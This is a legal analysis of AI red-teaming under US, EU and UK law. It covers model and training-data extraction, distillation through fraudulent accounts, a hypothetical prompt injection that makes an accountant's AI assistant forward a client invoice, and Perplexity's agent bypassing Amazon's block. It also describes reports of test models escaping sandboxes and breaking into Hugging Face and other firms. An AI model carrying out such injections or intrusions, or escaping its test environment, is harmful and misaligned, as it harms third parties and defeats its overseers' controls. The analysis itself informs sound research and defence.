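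| OpenEvidence v. Veracity Health | Competitor and its co-founder | Settled, autumn 2025 | None reported |
| OpenEvidence v. Doximity | Competitor | Settled, October 2026 | CFAA claim survived a motion to dismiss; no final decision |

This table omits scraping suits. In some of them, the AI company is the one accused of circumvention. Sookman (2025) notes that the decision rejecting Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim against OpenAI was the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

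None of the defendants in the four suits was an independent researcher testing a model in good faith. The suits are not a complete list of cases, so such a researcher may have been sued or charged elsewhere. Criminal charges can stay sealed for a long time, and a dispute that ends with a lawyer's letter may never become public. Still, the supporters of the 2024 exemption did not cite any Section 1201 threat against an AI researcher, though an example would have helped their case.

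The line between a competitor and a researcher is also less clear than the table makes it look. Pathway said it was only evaluating a rival's product. OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's chatbots, which it compared to a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink, but it compared prompt injection to sneaking into the competitor's building for the recipe. By that standard, an academic who extracts and publishes a chatbot's hidden instructions has also taken the recipe, even though she isn't a competitor.

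A red-teamer who opened her account honestly, under her own name, would still be harder to sue successfully than any of these defendants. Microsoft could point to stolen keys, and OpenEvidence could point to borrowed identities in the Pathway and Doximity cases. A company suing her would have to persuade a judge that her prompts alone amounted to hacking.

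## Copying a model or recovering its training data

A red-teamer who queries a model in bulk, the fifth test case, may obtain something that belongs to someone else, whereas a jailbreaker usually gets an answer that nobody already owned. Model extraction can yield parameters that the provider considers its property, and training-data extraction can yield a novelist's work or a private person's phone number. The provider therefore has claims against the red-teamer that it would not have against a jailbreaker, and the people whose work or personal information she extracted may have claims too.

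Copying a model can be a normal part of security testing. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe two researchers who copied the model behind Proofpoint's email filter, practiced on the copy, and then wrote emails that got past the real filter. The researchers' attack was the first on a machine-learning system to be listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

### Two demonstrations on production models

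*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT had memorized training text that could be extracted with a new kind of prompt. The prompt made the model abandon its chatbot style and produce raw text, some of it word for word from its training data. ChatGPT had seemed to have memorized very little because older extraction methods recovered almost no training text from it.

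The researchers spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They confirmed these by matching them against nine terabytes of public training data. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. Of the 15,000 model outputs the researchers checked, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. They estimated that the model had memorized around a gigabyte of text.

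The team discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tested. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning people who tried the attack that they might be violating OpenAI's terms.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered parameters instead of text. For under $20, the team obtained the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word. The attack also revealed each model's width (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage), which is a clue to its overall size. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the model Nasr's team had attacked, they measured only the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost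 under $2,000.

One layer is not enough to run a copy of a model, but AI companies had kept even these basic facts secret, citing competition and the risk that attackers could use them.

Carlini's team got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, confirmed the results with the company, and deleted the data. They also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Getting approval first is the safest course legally because it removes nearly every claim the provider could bring, though third parties, such as an author whose text the model reproduces, could still bring their own.

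*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a later theoretical paper, examines whether an efficient procedure could fully copy a simplified type of language model using only queries.

### Whether bulk querying is hacking or circumvention

A researcher who extracts parameters or training data through her own account, without the provider's approval, very probably breaks her contract. She probably violates neither the CFAA nor Section 1201. The outcome of a trade-secret claim is the hardest to predict.

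Siva Kumar and colleagues reached the same conclusions under the CFAA about model extraction and two attacks that infer facts about training data. They found no violation on the narrow reading of the access offense, which is the better guide since *Van Buren*, and a possible violation on the broad reading if the provider's terms forbid reverse engineering or building databases from the system's answers. They found no intentional damage, because the system still works as well as before.

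The researcher's argument is slightly weaker for copying a model or recovering its training data than for an ordinary jailbreak. A jailbroken answer does not exist until the model writes it, but the weights are already on a server she cannot open, and the memorized text is stored in them in some form. The weights and text are therefore closer to the "off limits" information the Supreme Court described. She can still argue that she opened no file and only studied what the provider sent her. A court would probably accept this, though confidence in that prediction is moderate. Her position would be much worse if she used leaked keys, returned after a clear ban, or sent enough traffic to slow the service for other customers, which could count as damage.

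Section 1201 applies differently to the two kinds of extraction because only recovering training data clearly involves a copyrighted work. The answers a researcher collects in model extraction are usually not copyrighted, and the weights may not be either. Evading a rate limit to collect more answers is therefore probably not a violation, even though the judges in the SearchGuard cases accepted that disguising automated queries can be circumvention.

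Training-data extraction is riskier, because a passage from a recent novel is certainly copyrighted. A provider could argue that training a model not to recite the novel controls access to it, but the novelist usually won't have authorized that safeguard. That could change if a publisher licenses its articles for training on condition that the model does not reproduce them. The AI company could then point to that condition, much as Reddit pointed to its contract with Google, and the researcher would have to rely on the Copyright Office's view that clever prompts do not circumvent anything.

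### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights fit this description well. The model's width or the list of its training data sources might too, but a public web page that the model has memorized does not.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, acquiring a trade secret is unlawful only if someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to discover how it was made.

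Calculating a model's last layer from its answers looks very much like reverse engineering. A provider could object that a reverse engineer normally possesses the product, whereas a hosted model's customers never receive the model. The researcher could reply that the answers are the product, since they are what the provider sells.

Providers' terms usually forbid reverse engineering, but breaching them may not make it improper under trade-secret law. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal trial court in California dismissed a trade-secret claim against a company that had allegedly reverse engineered software in breach of its license, because reverse engineering alone is not improper under California's trade-secret statute. The owner could sue for breach of contract instead.

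A provider's best precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes one at a time, and the defendants used a program to take millions of them from its database. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public. It upheld a judgment against the defendants in 2024. Someone who collects millions of answers to imitate a model does something similar. The comparison is weaker for Carlini's method, which cost less than $20 and did not require collecting a database.

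Opening accounts under false identities weakens the defense considerably, because misrepresentation is an improper means. Publishing the result also lets the provider claim a larger loss, because a secret loses its protection once it is generally known. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for trade-secret theft, but they must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Most academic work does not meet these requirements.

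### Copyright, personal data and contract

A researcher who extracts training data copies any copyrighted passage she recovers, and copies it again if she prints it in a paper. Any infringement claim belongs to the author or publisher, not the AI company. She would have a good fair-use defense if she quoted only enough to prove that the model memorized the text. The defense would be weaker if she released all the text she recovered, since that could begin to replace the originals.

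AI companies may be more upset by such research than authors are, because authors can use the results as evidence against the companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and showed the court long passages from its articles that a GPT model had reproduced. Two months later, OpenAI said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It made this accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, not in a claim under the CFAA.

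The United States has no general federal privacy law that would stop a researcher from recovering personal data this way. California's consumer privacy law exempts lawfully public information and applies mainly to businesses above a certain size, so it seldom reaches a university or a person working alone. Publishing the data is riskier, because in many states people can sue someone who publishes highly offensive private facts about them without a legitimate public interest. A researcher can avoid most of this risk by masking names and contact details. She should also protect her own files, because measuring how much a model leaks means collecting the leaked data.

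The provider's strongest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's ban on automated extraction covers both copying a model and recovering its training data. Its rule on training new models covers only those that compete, which might not include a small copy that a graduate student trains only to study. Anthropic's rule on training applies whether or not the new model competes.

The researcher may have an unusual defense, which is that copyright law displaces the provider's contract claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California held that it displaced X's contract claims over the copying of public posts, because X was trying to create a private copyright in material that its users owned. The researcher could raise the same objection against a provider that uses its terms to control text nobody owns. The argument is untested for AI output, and it would not stop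 the provider from closing her account.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Since early 2026, however, American developers have accused Chinese laboratories of using it to copy their models on an industrial scale.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reports that three laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its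 traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

The US government soon took up the accusations. In April, the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, and the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* pointed out that the public debate still relied on the targeted companies' disclosures, which did not show how much any laboratory depended on distillation. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

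In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. China had already objected to the threat of sanctions and urged the United States to stop politicizing technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

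None of the American companies appears to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. A judgment would be hard to collect in China, and the legal claims are uncertain even against a defendant in California. A suit would also draw attention to the companies' own conduct, since authors and artists are suing them for training models on their work without permission.

Sanctions have been slow as well. The main option is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of mid-October, the government had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*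 (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) joined the House's select committee on China in recommending that the government penalize illicit extraction.

### Whether measures against competitors would catch researchers

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is the bill that has advanced furthest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in April by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that the full House had passed it, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January.

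The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The definition applies only if the person also evades an access control, uses false or unauthorized credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the President could freeze their property in the United States.

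The bill covers only foreign persons, so an American researcher could not end up on this list. It applies to any foreign person, Chinese or not, who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they live. Some of Carlini's co-authors worked at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. OpenAI's approval would have protected them, but a Swiss team that trained a small copy of a model without permission, just to study its weaknesses, would fit the definition. The State Department would probably never list such a team, but the original text contains no research exception that would prevent it.

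Training-data extraction mostly falls outside the definition, because someone who measures what a model has memorized is not building another model. But the government could infer a person's purpose from the volume and pattern of her queries and her use of several accounts. A large academic experiment can look much like commercial copying on those measures.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that its definition relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. She would limit the definition to account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbors for academic research and legitimate security testing. This is a sensible change, and the sponsors would give up little, since the campaigns Anthropic described all involved fraudulent accounts.

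Other proposals could affect American researchers more directly. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for Congress to address how distillation relates to trade-secret theft. If Congress declared extraction by query to be an improper means, both American researchers and Chinese laboratories could lose the reverse-engineering defense. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the federal standards agency NIST define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. The bill concerns four foreign countries, but providers could easily apply the resulting standards to every customer.

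Senators have introduced two more bills. The BLADE Act targets foreign actors (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The second bill would help AI companies work together against model theft (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). If companies cooperate more, a researcher whom one provider mistakes for a copier could lose access to several models at once.

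The companies' own defenses already affect researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Zhou reports that in October the company also began restricting users from editing conversation history, which some safety tests need to do.

The three security agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could damage research more than a ban would. They also advise companies to watch for signs such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, but a red-teamer starting a large experiment may do the same. She could collect weeks of altered answers, publish them as findings about the model, and never learn why other researchers get different results.

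## Testing agents that can reach other people's systems

A provider's approval, like the one Carlini's team got from OpenAI, protects a researcher much less when she tests an agent connected to mailboxes, shops or company networks, because the provider can waive its own claims against her but can't give her permission to enter somebody else's computer.

### Why an agent's access raises the risk

A jailbreak that would make a chatbot produce text may make an agent send an email, buy something or delete a folder, because the agent's user has connected it to her accounts. The mail server or shop carries out the agent's requests because the log-in is valid.

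Testing an agent that can reach other people's systems increases the number of people who can sue. The owner of a mailbox, the owner's employer and the mail provider might each have a CFAA claim against the researcher. The researcher may also obtain real data, such as a client's bank details, and deleting it later does not change the fact that it was obtained.

Damage is also easier to prove, because an agent that deletes an email has impaired the availability of data. A company that finds a stranger's instructions in its mail system will probably pay someone to investigate, and the bill can easily exceed $5,000. Any number of agents may read instructions on a public web page, and if those instructions cause damage to ten or more computers within a year, the maximum sentence for intentional damage rises from one year to ten.

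### Who could consent to a planted instruction

In the sixth test case, the researcher plants text that makes another person's agent act. Suppose she emails an accountant she has never met and includes an instruction for the accountant's AI assistant to find the latest client invoice and forward it to her, and the assistant does so.

Several parties have a say over part of what happened, and none of them can consent to all of it.

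| Party | What it can permit | What it cannot permit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Attacks on its own model and servers | Reading a customer's mail |
| Deployer, the company that built the assistant on the model | Tests of its product on demonstration accounts | Opening customers' real mailboxes, unless they have agreed |
| User, or her firm if it controls the account | Use of the mailbox | Attacks on the model or on other companies' computers |
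| Mail provider, or any other site the agent enters | Access to its own computers | An intrusion on its customers' privacy |

The red-teamer's obvious defense under the CFAA is that she never entered anything, because she only sent an email, as anyone may, and the assistant opened the invoice. She could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Amazon case, since Perplexity also sent instructions to software that then acted inside someone else's account. But Perplexity's customers had asked for help with their shopping, whereas the accountant hadn't asked for anything. And if an assistant is only a tool, as the court held, then the red-teamer is the person who used it to open the invoice. Her defense is even weaker under California's section 502. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the state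 law looks to "the person accessing or causing the access".

She very probably violates the CFAA, though there seems to be no reported decision on a planted instruction of this kind. If the instruction had told the assistant to delete the invoice, prosecutors could also charge intentional damage, which does not require proof of unauthorized access.

A second federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, applies because the target is a mailbox. It prohibits intentionally accessing a facility that provides an electronic communication service, such as a mail server, without authorization or beyond it, and thereby obtaining, altering or blocking access to a stored communication. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), the Fifth Circuit held that the Act does not cover messages and photos stored on a person's own phone, so an assistant that reads only mail already downloaded to a laptop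 may fall outside it. Courts also disagree about whether the Act still protects an email that the recipient has opened.

The Act exempts conduct authorized by the service provider, or by a user with respect to messages from or meant for that user. The red-teamer might argue that the accountant had authorized the assistant to read everything in the mailbox. *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) is a serious obstacle to this argument. Litigants had used a plainly invalid subpoena to get an internet provider to hand over emails, and the Ninth Circuit held that the provider's consent did not count. The court compared the Act to trespass law, under which permission obtained by deceit can be invalid. An instruction hidden from the account's owner looks at least as deceptive as an invalid subpoena.

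A first offense under the Stored Communications Act carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the purpose was commercial gain or another crime or tort. Victims can sue without meeting the CFAA's $5,000 threshold. The Act sets minimum damages of $1,000, though the Fourth Circuit requires proof of some actual harm before awarding them. The Justice Department's promise not to charge good-faith security research covers only the CFAA, so it does not formally protect a researcher from a charge under this Act.

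A less intrusive experiment carries less risk. The planted text might ask the assistant only to include a particular harmless word in its next reply to the researcher. That reply would show that the assistant had obeyed, but it would not reveal anyone's invoice. She would have caused no damage and probably very little loss. Some risk would remain, because she would still have used a stranger's assistant without asking, and courts interpret "obtaining information" broadly.

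### The same test on the researcher's own accounts

The red-teamer could learn most of this without involving the accountant. She can open two mailboxes, fill one with invented invoices, connect the assistant to it, and send the malicious email from the other. She would then be the user whose consent the Stored Communications Act requires, she would be authorized to use both accounts, and only fictional data would be at risk.

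The remaining problem is mostly contractual. Anthropic's terms forbid prompt injection against its safeguards without the company's approval, whoever owns the mailbox. She also has to watch where the agent runs. Some agents work in a browser on the provider's servers, and if her instruction makes such an agent explore the machine it runs on, she is testing the provider's computers rather than her own. If she plants her text on a web page, she should password-protect the page so that strangers' agents don't read it.

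Tests on her own accounts can't show whether an accounting firm's settings would have stopped the email, or whether a real user would have noticed. To find out, she needs both the developer and a participating firm to agree.

Even an agent on her own account can enter a computer whose owner doesn't want it there, for example if she sends it shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began over whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into a site whose owner objects. The courts have not given a final answer.

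PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts the events as alleged in Amazon's complaint. Amazon told Perplexity that agents in Amazon's store must act openly, and that Perplexity could not use its Comet browser's agent there. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On October 31, it sent a formal letter accusing Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent's identity and putting customers' data at risk (Amazon, 2025).

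Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and section 502. Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). Her reasoning came from *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook's objection outweighed its users' consent. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The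 order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Her ruling worried researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union told the appeals court in April that Amazon's interpretation would chill journalism and public-interest research, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objects instead that Amazon's rules about agents are addressed to its users, so if anyone broke them, it was the customers.

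On August 4 the panel lifted the injunction because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the court distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since much of it was a worry that the assistant might not pick the best product or price.

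The court did not decide whether a customer's permission would have been enough. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges had no need to consider authorization once they had settled who accessed the site. If a company's own servers access a site for a customer after the owner has objected, *Power Ventures* is still the closest precedent, and it favors the owner.

EFF, which had supported Perplexity in the appeal, welcomed the ruling as useful to people who only build tools that others use. That is somewhat reassuring for a red-teamer who publishes a testing agent, but one who runs the agent herself is in the position of Perplexity's customer, who the court said is the one accessing Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asked where this leaves Perplexity's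 users and whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against them. The court's concern about exposing users to criminal liability suggests it would resist such claims, but it did not rule them out. It also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. That is the latest appellate step, and the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

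Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that it accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, it will have disproved the fact on which the August decision rested. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

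Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, the evening before it filed that complaint. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture customers' log-in details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see passwords.

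Until a notice like this appears, a researcher who lets an agent browse a shop from her own account has at most broken the shop's terms. Once it appears, the shop has objected to what she is doing, though it bars only her agent and still accepts her as a customer. She can argue that this is a limit on how she uses the site, which *Van Buren* leaves to contract law. She probably has the stronger argument, but disguising the agent to get past the block would weaken it, and a personal letter telling her to stay out would weaken it much more.

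### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their own models had entered other people's computers during tests the companies had authorized.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, summarizes the first two disclosures. In early July, OpenAI tested how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with one link to outside software. On July 9 they found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward some days later.

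OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. Anthropic found that several Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected.

Other developers have had similar incidents. According to Uren's *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

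### Whether anyone intended the intrusions

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the Hugging Face intrusion to a Senate hearing in late September. He said that any long report on the incident would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

The comparison to an employee adds an intent that the law can attribute to the company. An employee who breaks into a computer means to do it, but the Ninth Circuit calls an agent a tool, and a tool has no intent to attribute. The CFAA's main offenses require intentional access without authorization, so a prosecutor would need to find a person at OpenAI who intended the models to enter someone else's system.

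Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped shape its policy on good-faith research, doubts that such a case would succeed. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose model intruded on someone else's system could say it had no idea this might happen. After the second, third or fourth incident, he says, no company can claim that, and the next intrusion is at least knowing.

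The statute requires more than awareness of a risk, though Kajunju is right that companies can no longer credibly claim ignorance. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offense to require a more deliberate state of mind. A company that knows an escape is possible but takes serious steps to prevent one does not intend the escape.

Cohen and colleagues propose getting around this with section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. Running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet might well be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris*, in which the defendant's program spread without further direction from him, and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a trial court let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged cars.

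This offense is hard to apply because it, too, requires intentional access without authorization. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. A private plaintiff under the CFAA would face the same difficulty, because the plaintiff must prove a violation of the statute before recovering any loss.

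Bailey's doubt is therefore probably justified where nobody directed the intrusion and the company stopped it once it knew. An ordinary negligence suit fits these facts better, since the test is whether the company took reasonable care. Uren calls the incidents foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented, which is close to what a plaintiff would argue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build, and some of the people Johnson interviewed want new laws.

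### What this means for people who run such tests

The argument about intent protects a careful evaluator much better than a careless one, and it stops protecting anyone who sees what is happening and lets it continue. A red-teamer might leave an agent running overnight with instructions to break into a practice machine. If the agent gets into a stranger's server, she did not intend that access. But if she sees the stranger's address in the log the next morning and lets the agent continue, she intends the access that follows.

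The tester's instructions to the agent also matter. She may tell it to attack a machine she owns, but telling it to "find a vulnerable server and get in" is ordering it to break into someone else's computer, even if the agent picks which one.

An evaluator should enforce the test's boundary through the network itself, because Anthropic's models had been told they were offline when they were not. She should also read the logs soon after each test, because two of the three victims noticed nothing, and in such cases the tester may be the only person who can warn them.

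Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. This record can help a company defend itself against an accusation of recklessness, but it can also be used against the company if it shows that someone predicted the escape and went ahead without fixing the link. Evaluators should still keep a record, and they should act on the risks it identifies.

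Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, so federal prosecutors have a reason to look closely at these cases. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove.

### Disputes over the rules of a bug bounty

Researchers can also enter a company's systems on purpose, believing the rules allow it, and then find that the company disagrees. Suppose an AI company runs a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. A security startup has its agents attack the company, and the agents get into the company's business systems through another firm's software and reach customers' contact details.

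The company says the startup broke the rules of the program. The startup replies that it followed research standards.

Research standards describe how a careful professional behaves, for example by taking no more data than she needs to prove a flaw, but they don't give her permission to enter a system. Only the owner can give that permission, and the rules of a bounty program define its extent.

A tester's legal risk depends heavily on which kind of rule she breaks. If she enters a system that isn't on the program's list of systems she may test, she has no authorization there, and behaving carefully inside it hardly helps her. If she enters a listed system but looks at more records than the rules allow, she can reasonably argue that she only misused access she already had. That argument is weaker if the program made its permission conditional on following every rule.

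The AI company can invite people to attack its own accounts and servers, but it can't give permission to attack a software supplier's computers, so a bounty hunter who passes through them needs the supplier's permission too. The customers whose details were exposed had no say in the testing. A tester who finds that the attack would go through another company's product would be safer stopping to ask both companies before going on, even though a real attacker would continue.

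## The law outside the United States

Many countries have hacking laws that resemble the CFAA, partly because their governments have joined the same treaty. These laws differ on what makes access unlawful, whether a person must get past a security barrier, whether hacking tools are illegal, and whether good faith protects a researcher. The differences can determine whether something as ordinary as borrowing a colleague's access key is illegal.

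### The treaties and the EU directive

The main international treaty on hacking is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and most of Europe. Article 2 requires each member to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right". A member may narrow the offense by requiring that the person infringe a security measure or act with dishonest intent, and much of the variation between national laws comes from these options.

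Article 6 requires members to ban making or distributing hacking tools and passwords for use in an offense. It excludes tools for "authorised testing or protection" of a computer system, which mainly helps testers who have permission.

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish access without right where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor, and allows them to go further. Under Recital 17, in the directive's non-binding introduction, breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach would be the only basis for the prosecution. The US Supreme Court took roughly the same position eight years later in *Van Buren*. A European jailbreaker can cite the recital, but a national court may find that its country's statute is broader.

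The UN General Assembly adopted a separate cybercrime convention in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi the following October. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. Article 53 lists measures that states may take to prevent cybercrime. One is recognizing the contributions of the "legitimate activities of security researchers", to the extent that domestic law permits them. A state that prohibits this work can comply without changing its law, so the article gives researchers almost no protection. Countries are already legislating with the convention in mind. Malaysia's parliament passed a bill in 2026 that is meant to satisfy both treaties (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026, *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*).

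### Unauthorized access in the United Kingdom

Britain has a broad computer-crime offense and no defense for research. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if she knows the access is unauthorized. She does not have to defeat a security barrier or obtain anything, and the computer she uses can be her own laptop. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

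Section 17 defines access as altering, copying or using a program or data, or having it output. This is much broader than *Van Buren*'s idea of access as entering a computer. Anyone who gets an answer from a chatbot has used a program and had data output, so a British case would depend on consent. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it.

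The two leading cases involve people who had some permission. In *DPP v Bignell*, two police officers had a computer operator look up records for their private use, and the court found no offense under section 1. The facts resemble Van Buren's, except that he ran the search himself. In *Allison*, an employee who was allowed to open certain client accounts obtained data from other accounts that she knew she was not allowed to open. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that section 1 covered this. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the case means that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of her authority.

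The Lords did not reject the result in *Bignell*, but they explained it narrowly: the officers had only made a request to an operator, who stayed within his own authority. British law therefore has no clear equivalent of the *Van Buren* rule that an improper purpose does not make permitted access a crime. Wilson (2019) argues in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* that using terms of service to define authorization has turned what would otherwise be civil breaches into crimes.

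### Jailbreaks and access keys under British law

In the first test case, a subscriber jailbreaks a model from her own account. She probably does not violate the CFAA in the United States, but her defense is weaker in Britain. A prosecutor there could argue that the provider's terms, which expressly forbid jailbreaking, set a clearly defined limit. She would also find it hard to deny knowing about that limit if she had just read a refusal and was rewording her request to get around it.

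The red-teamer can answer that "kind" of access refers to the forms of access in section 17. The Lords' example in *Allison* was that permission to view data might not include permission to copy or alter it. She has permission to use the model and receive its output, and a jailbroken answer is more output from the same program. The employee in *Allison*, by contrast, opened existing accounts that belonged to other people.

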